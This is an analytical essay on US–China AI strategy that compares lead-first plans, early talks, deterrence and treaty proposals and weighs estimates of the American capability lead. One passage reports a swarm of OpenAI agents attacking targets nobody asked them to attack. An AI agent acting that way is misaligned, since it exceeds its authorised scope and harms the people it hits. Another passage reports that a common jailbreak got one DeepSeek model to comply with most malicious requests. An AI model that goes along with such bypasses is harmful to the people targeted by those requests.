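# Whether to Secure a Decisive AI Lead Before Negotiating with China or to Open Talks Now

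## The choice between building a lead first and talking now

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each government regards AI as central to their rivalry. Both also have reason to fear that malicious people could use AI to cause harm, or that no one could control it. American strategists disagree about when to negotiate with China over these dangers. Some want to wait until the United States has a decisive lead, an advantage so large that China could neither catch up nor resist militarily, before offering terms. Others want to negotiate now, while neither government can be sure of winning.

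Both camps expect their approach to lead to an agreement, but they disagree about how the two governments would act. A large American lead might persuade China to accept limits, or it might drive China to sabotage or attack before the lead became permanent. An early agreement might hold, or either government might break it if it saw a chance to pull ahead.

### The terms of the dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them in the United States, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of compute, the processing power of specialised chips, and serving it to customers takes more. American companies design the best of these chips, while companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands provide much of the manufacturing, memory and chipmaking machinery.

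That supply chain gives Washington leverage through export controls, the American and allied limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing for tighter controls, describes how China gets around them. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing restricted chips. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in, say, a Southeast Asian data centre, because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. And the government can relax the controls when it likes. Lawder, writing for Reuters in May 2026, noted that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, the second most powerful chip from the American company Nvidia.

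Distillation is a cheaper way to close a gap. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which copies some of the stronger model's abilities without the cost of developing them. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The company sells the models and competes with the laboratories it accuses, so it is not a neutral source. But its paper cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. If American advances leak out this way, a lead may never grow large enough to be decisive.

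Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Chinese laboratories have released many of their models this way, although Anthropic sees them starting to keep their best ones private. Open weights complicate any agreement about who may use a dangerous model, because a government cannot withhold a model that is already on thousands of private computers.

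Superintelligence usually means AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody has built that. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. The executive order, issued on 29 September, leaves existing legal definitions alone (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). It applies the new name to the old statutory definition of AI, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set.

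The two meanings are easy to confuse in diplomacy. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, China agreed in September to use the new name too, and the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". That dialogue is about AI in general, whereas a treaty to ban superintelligence, which some American politicians want, would cover only hypothetical systems that surpass people. The spelling helps a little to distinguish the two meanings, since the industry generally uses one word and the executive order uses two, with capitals.

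### Mythos Preview and the return to talks

Before 2026 the two governments had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and the Trump administration at first showed little interest in another. That changed because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic released to a limited group of partners in April 2026. Anthropic reported that in a few weeks its staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its security researchers wrote that the model could also exploit such flaws when a user directed it to. According to Anthropic, the oldest flaw they had found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known chiefly for its security.

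Attackers and defenders can both use such a tool. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A criminal group with the same access could have used those bugs to break into users' computers. Anthropic therefore held the model back from general release. This gave defenders time to repair their systems, but it could not stop another developer from building a similar model.

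Officials told a newspaper that shared alarm over Mythos in Beijing and Washington had prompted quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). On 14 May, at a summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

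Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter essay by a participant in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, explains why one government could not deal with the problem alone. If Washington required a safety review before any company released a model as capable as Mythos, American releases would slow down, and Chinese developers would catch up unless Beijing imposed a similar review. If Washington locked such models away and Beijing did not, terrorists and criminals could get the same abilities from Chinese models. This is the essayist's reconstruction of American thinking, but the incentives are easy to follow, and they get stronger as China's lag shrinks.

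Bessent had another explanation. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the two countries could hold "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", and he doubted that the same discussions would be taking place if China were that far ahead. In April, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, he had praised the model as a step that would keep America ahead. The two explanations point to different policies. If China agreed to talk because of the American lead, a bigger lead might bring larger concessions. If it agreed because both countries fear hackers, a bigger lead adds little, and the time to talk is while the fear is fresh. The events of spring 2026 fit either explanation, because Mythos was both a sign of American strength and a cause of the alarm about hacking.

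### Four positions

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, sets out the lead-first strategy most fully. He would have the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will decisively win. The United States would promise non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept a regime to stop the spread of superintelligence. Until then, he thinks the United States should stay ahead and stop China from stealing the means to catch up.

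Anthropic holds a second position, which is to widen the lead while keeping up a limited conversation about safety. In its paper, it calls for tighter export controls and action against distillation, with the aim of an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also supports dialogue with Chinese AI experts, and expects that dialogue to go best when the American advantage is large. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a moment when victory becomes clear, because that is when the United States would make its offer. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a continuing contest for advantage, and objects even to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line.

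The Trump administration's approach in 2026 looks much like this second position. It agreed to a dialogue and a warning channel, but in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A third group would rely on deterrence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is the best-known proponent of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* accepts that MAIM could arise but calls it "a profoundly uneasy balance" that might escalate into open war.

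Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants serious talks on limits now. In May 2026, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. In September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would bind the United States first. It would permanently ban superintelligence at home, pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements with the same aims.

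Many people take a position between these. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, expected no treaty from the autumn talks but wanted the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. This approach favors early engagement, meaning talks that do not wait for a larger lead, but does not demand a ban.

### What talks could produce

"Talks with China" covers at least three different products, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from running them together.

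The least demanding form of talks is contact, meaning regular meetings and a line through which each government warns the other of a serious AI incident. Neither side gives up any capability. In September 2026, both governments confirmed that they would set up such a channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose, so the channel's usefulness depends on details still to come. Senators were divided when Semafor asked them about the idea in May. Republican James Lankford backed it and Democrat Andy Kim was open to it, but Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was trustworthy and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

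Shared rules on use or testing are more demanding. A rule on use forbids some applications of AI but lets both countries keep improving their models. Under President Biden, the two governments affirmed that only humans would control nuclear weapons. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes more such rules, including a mutual promise not to target civilian infrastructure. It also suggests a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crosses a defined capability threshold, so that defenders can repair their systems before attackers get anything comparable.

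American officials have reason to want rules that make Chinese developers test models better before release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Some Chinese practice is stronger, though. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's.

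Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for exchanging test methods, which would not require either side to trust the other. Each country would adopt better tests because it wanted safer systems for itself, whatever the other did. He admits that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build it. His rule of thumb is to share a technique if it would make a model, say, 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. Unlike Bessent's argument, Sheehan's does not depend on an American lead, although the two men support much the same talks.

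Binding limits on development would require each country to forgo systems it could otherwise build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and banning dangerous research, while people go on using today's safe applications. The essay that warns about MAIM describes a milder version that would take effect only if models came too close to posing a global threat.

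The four strategies do differ on binding limits. Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty "fanciful" because a country could leave it secretly or suddenly, and the temptation to do so would be too great if a few months' lead were decisive. He does want limits on China's AI, but only after the United States has won and can enforce them. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real enforcement are probably impossible for now and would treat one as a bonus. The Carnegie commentary rejects a grand bargain and any trade of "chips for safety", in which Washington would loosen export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Sanders sees a treaty as the goal. A government following any of the four strategies could set up a hotline, so the 2026 channel is weak evidence that Washington has chosen among them.

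Nearly everyone in this argument appeals to nuclear history, but they draw different lessons from it. Aschenbrenner cites the nonproliferation regime, backed by American power, as the only path shown to work. Sanders cites the arms control that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated when their countries were heavily armed equals. *Before parity* concludes from the Soviet case that credible talks about control will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities, which is nearly the opposite of the lead-first view. The situation in 1945 is a closer parallel than any of these, because the United States had a new weapon that its rival did not yet have, and President Truman's advisers disagreed about when to approach that rival. Secretary of State James Byrnes wanted to use the advantage first, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson wanted to approach Moscow while the advantage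 was still fresh.

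## How a lead is supposed to produce an agreement

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 plan has six steps. The United States secures its AI laboratories against theft, builds the largest computing clusters on its own soil, forms a coalition of democracies, gets about two years ahead of China, lets China see that it will lose, and then offers terms.

### From locked laboratories to an offer

Security comes first because Aschenbrenner thinks China could otherwise catch up by theft. In Situational Awareness he attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and he thinks that within a few years the American advantage in algorithms may be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But someone could explain the essentials in an hour's phone call. Stealing a finished model's weights would do more damage. If the model could do AI research, China could set copies of it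 to work on building better AI, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion, and might reach superintelligence first by being less careful. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could keep out Chinese intelligence services without the government's help. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and work in sealed facilities like those where officials read classified documents.

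The second step concerns electricity more than chips. Aschenbrenner expected the largest clusters to need 100 gigawatts, and he noted that China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He praised the export controls but thought China had a reasonable chance of making adequate chips in large numbers, at some extra cost. His plan for a lead therefore depended mainly on guarding secrets and building quickly at home. He warned American companies against putting their clusters in dictatorships that offer easy money.

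The next step is to bring in allies. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner, who went on to found an AI investment firm, predicts that the US government will take charge of frontier AI development by 2027 or 2028. He models the alliance on the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. In the new alliance, Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, and NATO would contribute a wider industrial base. He also expects the allies to act as a check on how the United States uses its power.

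Aschenbrenner expects AI systems doing research to complete decades of weapons development in a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner even expects the country in the lead to be able to find and disable a rival's nuclear forces. The plan probably depends on this, because China would not have to accept anyone's terms if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

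Aschenbrenner gives two different versions of those terms. In his chapter on the race with China, the United States offers non-interference and shared peaceful benefits in exchange for nonproliferation, with safety norms added. In his chapter on the government project, the offer goes to a broad group of countries, including non-democracies. The United States again shares the peaceful benefits, and it also commits not to use superintelligence offensively against these countries. In return, they agree not to pursue their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI systems they deploy, and accept restrictions on dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses).

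The difference would matter in Beijing, because a promise of no offensive use rules out an attack, while a promise of non-interference would presumably also rule out helping Chinese dissidents or breaking through Chinese censorship. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain in either chapter how China could punish the United States for breaking its word, although he expects the United States to enforce China's side of the bargain if necessary. The versions also differ in timing, since only the first has the United States wait to make the offer until its victory is clear. He presents the second as a way to reduce the incentive to race, which an earlier offer would do better.

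### Why he expects an earlier treaty to fail

Aschenbrenner opposes negotiating first because of the risk of breakout, in which one side secretly or suddenly abandons an agreement to gain a decisive advantage. He argues that two governments worried enough about advanced AI to sign a safety treaty would also know that falling months behind could leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to cheat, partly out of fear that the other would do so first.

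Aschenbrenner contrasts an AI agreement with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals substantially but kept thousands of weapons each. If one had secretly built 500 extra warheads, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained it very little. If both had disarmed completely, a country that hid ten bombs would have had a monopoly. Aschenbrenner concludes that disarmament is unstable when the permitted numbers are very low or the technology is changing quickly, and he cites the Washington Naval Treaty and other arms limits after the First World War as examples. In his view, AI resembles disarmament to zero because a secret crash programme lasting a few months could be decisive.

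That conclusion depends on the premise that a lead of months is decisive. If an advantage of that size fades before the leader can use it, a treaty could survive some cheating. A treaty could also survive if each side could detect a crash programme early enough to respond. But rejecting the premise also weakens the case for racing, because a lead that isn't decisive cannot force China to negotiate. Aschenbrenner's position is at least consistent. It is harder to defend the view that small leads are decisive and early treaties easy, or that leads matter little and treaties are hopeless.

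The later agreement he hopes for would also be open to breakout. After an American victory, China would be too far behind to gain anything by cheating, but the United States could abandon the deal whenever it liked. The deal would be stable because only one party could still profit from breaking it.

### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead because he expects that developers may need to slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion, perhaps for six months, or move much of their compute to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but a country only two months ahead could fall behind.

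The United States would need the same lead both to convince China that it cannot catch up and to make time for safety work, and every month spent on safety narrows the gap that Beijing sees. A six-month delay would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months, which might be enough, but if safety takes years, the lead is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is nowhere near that long, he concludes that safety probably requires international coordination. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if a determined attempt at a deal had failed.

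Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks safety work needs much less extra time than Lifland does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he believes that one or two extra years, used to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. A two-year lead might just cover that delay, though little of the lead would then remain to persuade Beijing to agree. By Lifland's estimate, the lead would run out before the safety work was done, so the lead-first strategy would fail before China had to decide anything.

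### Amodei's coalition

In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente strategy", a term taken from the title of a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear, perhaps temporary, advantage in AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. It would use military superiority as pressure, while offering more and more countries a share in the benefits of AI in exchange for their support. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The coalition's worst adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same terms as everyone else.

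This plan can work gradually, without a single visible moment of victory. Third countries join first, and each new member gives China more to lose by staying out. But China would have to accept more than under Aschenbrenner's bargain, because the coalition's strategy is to promote democracy. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He wants them to use AI to get uncensored information into autocracies. He imagines every citizen there carrying an AI as skilled at organising resistance as Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. China's leaders would have to consider whether the Communist Party could survive such a bargain.

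Max Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark considers it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical preferences. He leads the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Amodei also has an interest in the debate, because the coalition would keep chips from labs that compete with his company.

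Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) sets out what membership would involve. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another and have to reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, but to join, China's government would still have to give up tools of repression that it uses at home. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. If some regimes never do, he wants the coalition to contain and outcompete them. In this version, the coalition could therefore succeed on its own terms without an agreement with China.

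By September Amodei was more worried about time. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The last of the three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible and with attention to verifying compliance. Amodei adds that the steps need not come strictly in order, so talks with Beijing could start before the democracies have finished organising themselves. This departs considerably from the 2024 plan, in which adversaries came to terms after isolation had left them no better choice. He kept up the pressure, however. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, and that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof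 that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

### Maximum pressure and a lead without end

Chris McGuire wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* for the Council on Foreign Relations before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He starts by arguing that an effective agreement is out of reach today because China believes it can catch up and does not fear American reprisal if it breaks its word. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, so he has a professional stake in the approach he recommends.

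McGuire compares three ways to change China's mind. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope it behaves well. It could close every loophole in the controls, which he thinks would widen the US lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Or it could leave things as they are and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. He considers only the second responsible, because the first relies on China's goodwill and the third on a disaster.

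Talks play a small part in his "maximum pressure" campaign. He would accept a regular dialogue if it dealt only with safety and excluded export controls. He thinks Chinese diplomats did not keep to those limits at Geneva in 2024. Such a dialogue could build relationships for later. He did not want Trump to seek an agreement in Beijing, only the conditions for one.

McGuire gives two reasons why China would agree to a deal and keep it. Once it was far behind and falling further, China would see American AI as a grave threat, and so would value a deal that limited it even modestly. It would then keep the deal because it would expect superior American models to detect any cheating and help Washington retaliate. This deal requires the United States to accept some limits on its own AI development, whereas Aschenbrenner's version offers China benefits and a promise of good behaviour but no such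 limits. Accepting limits makes the deal more attractive to Beijing but harder for Washington to accept, because a government that had worked for years to widen the gap would have to agree to hold back.

McGuire's own historical example does not fit his plan well. He points out that American–Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that within nine months of it the two countries had agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United States had been ahead in nuclear weapons for that entire period. This suggests that the lead was not enough, and that the two countries agreed only after a crisis frightened them both. McGuire rejects that path to an agreement as too dangerous. He could reply that a two-year lead in AI would frighten China more than the American nuclear lead frightened the Soviet Union, and he may be right, but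 the Cuban case does not show it.

Anthropic published its policy paper on 14 May 2026, the day Bessent announced the protocol on nonstate actors in Beijing. The company expects a lead to work gradually. A large lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, and would help democracies obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. It would also attract partners to the United States, which would enlarge the market for American AI and the coalition that sets global norms. If an American laboratory made a major advance in 2028, China would not match it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use that time to write the rules.

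Some of the benefits claimed for a lead do not depend on China signing anything. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable American lead would relieve that pressure in the United States. The effect in China is less clear, because laboratories trying to close a two-year gap might rush even more.

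The paper gives little detail on how a lead would produce an agreement. Anthropic does not specify which terms would be favourable or when the United States should propose them. The company expects the contest to have no finish line, so there is no point at which China has lost or at which Washington should stop building its lead and make an offer. A government that followed this advice could always find a reason to wait another year. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, had already asked a Senate subcommittee for policies to keep as large a lead as possible, and he proposed no negotiations with China.

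Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, responding to Amodei's September essay, pointed to Anthropic's commercial rivalry with Chinese open-source models. But the company has also turned away some business for the sake of its policy. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 it barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using its models.

### Must China lose, or only believe that it will?

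Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to negotiate because they will know that they cannot win. Taken literally, this depends only on what they believe. They might sign an agreement if they wrongly thought they were beaten, but would keep racing if they had lost without realising it. The first step of the plan is to guard American laboratories. If that keeps out Chinese spies, China's leaders will not be able to see how far ahead the United States is, and Washington would have to show them some evidence of its lead.

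Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suggests that a country can show a rival its lead without handing over the technology. Anthropic limited access to the model but described what it could do, and a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The analyst sounds alarmed, but alarm can make a country speed up as easily as give up. To conclude that it couldn't catch up, Beijing would need to know how fast the gap was growing, and much of that information would have to come from the American government, which has every reason to exaggerate.

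A bluff might therefore get China to sign, but the agreement would last only if China was right that it could not win. If China found that the lead was smaller than it had thought, it could restart its project in secret, and the breakout problem would return.

If China had already lost outright, it would have nothing left to bargain with. Aschenbrenner would make the offer once it is clear that the United States *will* win, partly to avoid a "feverish standoff" or last-ditch attempts at sabotage. The United States would want China's consent because China could still do damage. So the plan needs a period when China's defeat is certain enough for its leaders to give up but incomplete enough for the United States to want a deal. That period could be short. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months might be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, whereas the first American–Soviet talks on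 limiting strategic arms took two and a half years.

### Why a winner would keep its promises

The size of the lead also affects what China would accept. Suppose China values winning outright at 100, gives itself a 10 percent chance of winning, and would lose 3 by continuing to compete, whatever the outcome. Continuing is then worth 7, and China should take any offer it values more highly. If it sees only a 50 percent chance that the United States will keep its promises, and a broken promise is worth nothing, the promised terms have to be worth more than 14. Now suppose the American lead grows until China's chance of winning is 5 percent. Continuing is then worth only 2. But a more dominant United States is also harder to hold to its word, and if China sees only a 10 percent chance that it will do so, the promised terms have to be worth more than 20, so the United States must offer more than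 it did with the smaller lead.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the plan depends on whether American promises remain believable as American power grows. If China's trust had stayed at 50 percent, the price would have fallen to 4. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it after growing stronger.

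Some of the promises would be easy to keep. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could plausibly raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, so a small share of the benefits could be worth a great deal to China and cost the United States little. Sharing would also give other countries less reason to build rival systems. The promise of non-interference would be harder to keep. Once China had given up its project, it would have no threat with which to enforce that promise, and a later president could drop the policy. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone who had superintelligence would find it difficult to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power". He hopes the American constitutional tradition would restrain its use, and he expects allies to provide some checks, but neither would give China a say in what the United States did.

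Beijing could find more reasons for doubt in the writing of other supporters of an American lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He adds that a coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also describes a stronger position, that people cannot accept autocracy at all once AI is powerful enough to make it inescapable. Although the moral argument for this position is serious, an American government that accepted it could hardly also promise to leave the Chinese Communist Party alone. Chinese leaders would not know which view would prevail in Washington after a victory.

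In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) wants Washington to use the threat of throttling China's progress to obtain limits that bind both countries. He thinks China will not agree to slow down under a deal that fixes it permanently in second place. The United States would have to make that trade before it had won the AI race, while it still needed something from China.

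## How large the American lead is and whether it can become decisive

In 2026, most estimates put China's best public models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The lead-first strategy depends on a longer lead than that. Anthropic's plan calls for 12 to 24 months, McGuire's for 18 to 24, and Aschenbrenner's for about two years.

### Months and percentages

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks, or standard tests, covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each problem's difficulty from the results, then compared the trends for American and Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 matched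 GPT-5 in estimated ability, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test of translating programs into other languages, they scored 44% and 78%. A test on which the best models score close to 100% cannot show how far ahead they are. CAISI is part of the US government, which is one of the competitors, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek is not unusual in publishing flattering scores. SPAR, a research programme, found that laboratories report scores 5 percentage points higher on average than independent testers do, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories.

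*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. It also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which estimated that the gap fell from 9% in May to about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September.

Such percentages are hard to interpret, because many rankings use a scale with an arbitrary zero. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so DeepSeek's rating is 37% lower. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would shrink the gap to 20% without changing any prediction about which problems either model could solve. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given problem, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times DeepSeek's.

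A lag in months is easier to understand, but it depends on how fast the leader is moving. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index. It also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, a pace at which 8 points would take nearly seven months. Either the frontier moved faster than usual in 2026 or the timing of releases distorted the averages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the first possibility in *On Kimi K3*, writing that China was fewer months behind than before but "the months are denser now".

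Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, shows how much the gap varies by task. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American government institutes published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers hacking, a skill that matters more for a military comparison. They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best models used an average of 20 of these flaws to run code of their own choosing, which would let an attacker take over the target, but Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

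Estimates from the autumn differ on the size of the gap and on whether it is growing or shrinking. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three months behind. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might reach nine months as Washington tightened export controls and American companies cracked down on distillation. Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. None of these figures includes unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

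### Chips, and AI that speeds up research

People who argue that the lead can grow point first to chips. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. China also has American chips that it has bought, smuggled or rented, so its laboratories have more compute than these figures suggest. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

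Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, as well as to train bigger models. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in compute to produce one in algorithms too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic already spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

AI could widen the lead by helping with AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and it falls to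 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be a late one-off boost from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models, and Anthropic's doubled in speed about a year later. If this is right, the acceleration is little evidence that AI is improving itself.

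Even a real doubling of the American pace would lengthen China's lag slowly. Suppose American laboratories double their pace today, Chinese laboratories keep to the old one, and China starts eight months behind. The lag is 10 months after one year and 16 after two. It grows slowly at first because China is still working through advances that America made before it sped up. If the Americans move at only 1.4 times their old pace, the lag after two years is less than 13 months. The gap in ability grows much faster. In the doubling case, the United States is ahead after two years by 32 months of progress at the old pace.

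This example favors the United States, because China's laboratories are unlikely to stop advancing. Anthropic complains that they use American models to speed up their research.

### How better algorithms erode a compute advantage

Anthropic's May paper attributes most past gains in AI performance to using more compute. But on 4 December the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. The two accounts are compatible, because Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But if better algorithms drive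 progress, China can reach a given level of capability without matching the biggest American clusters.

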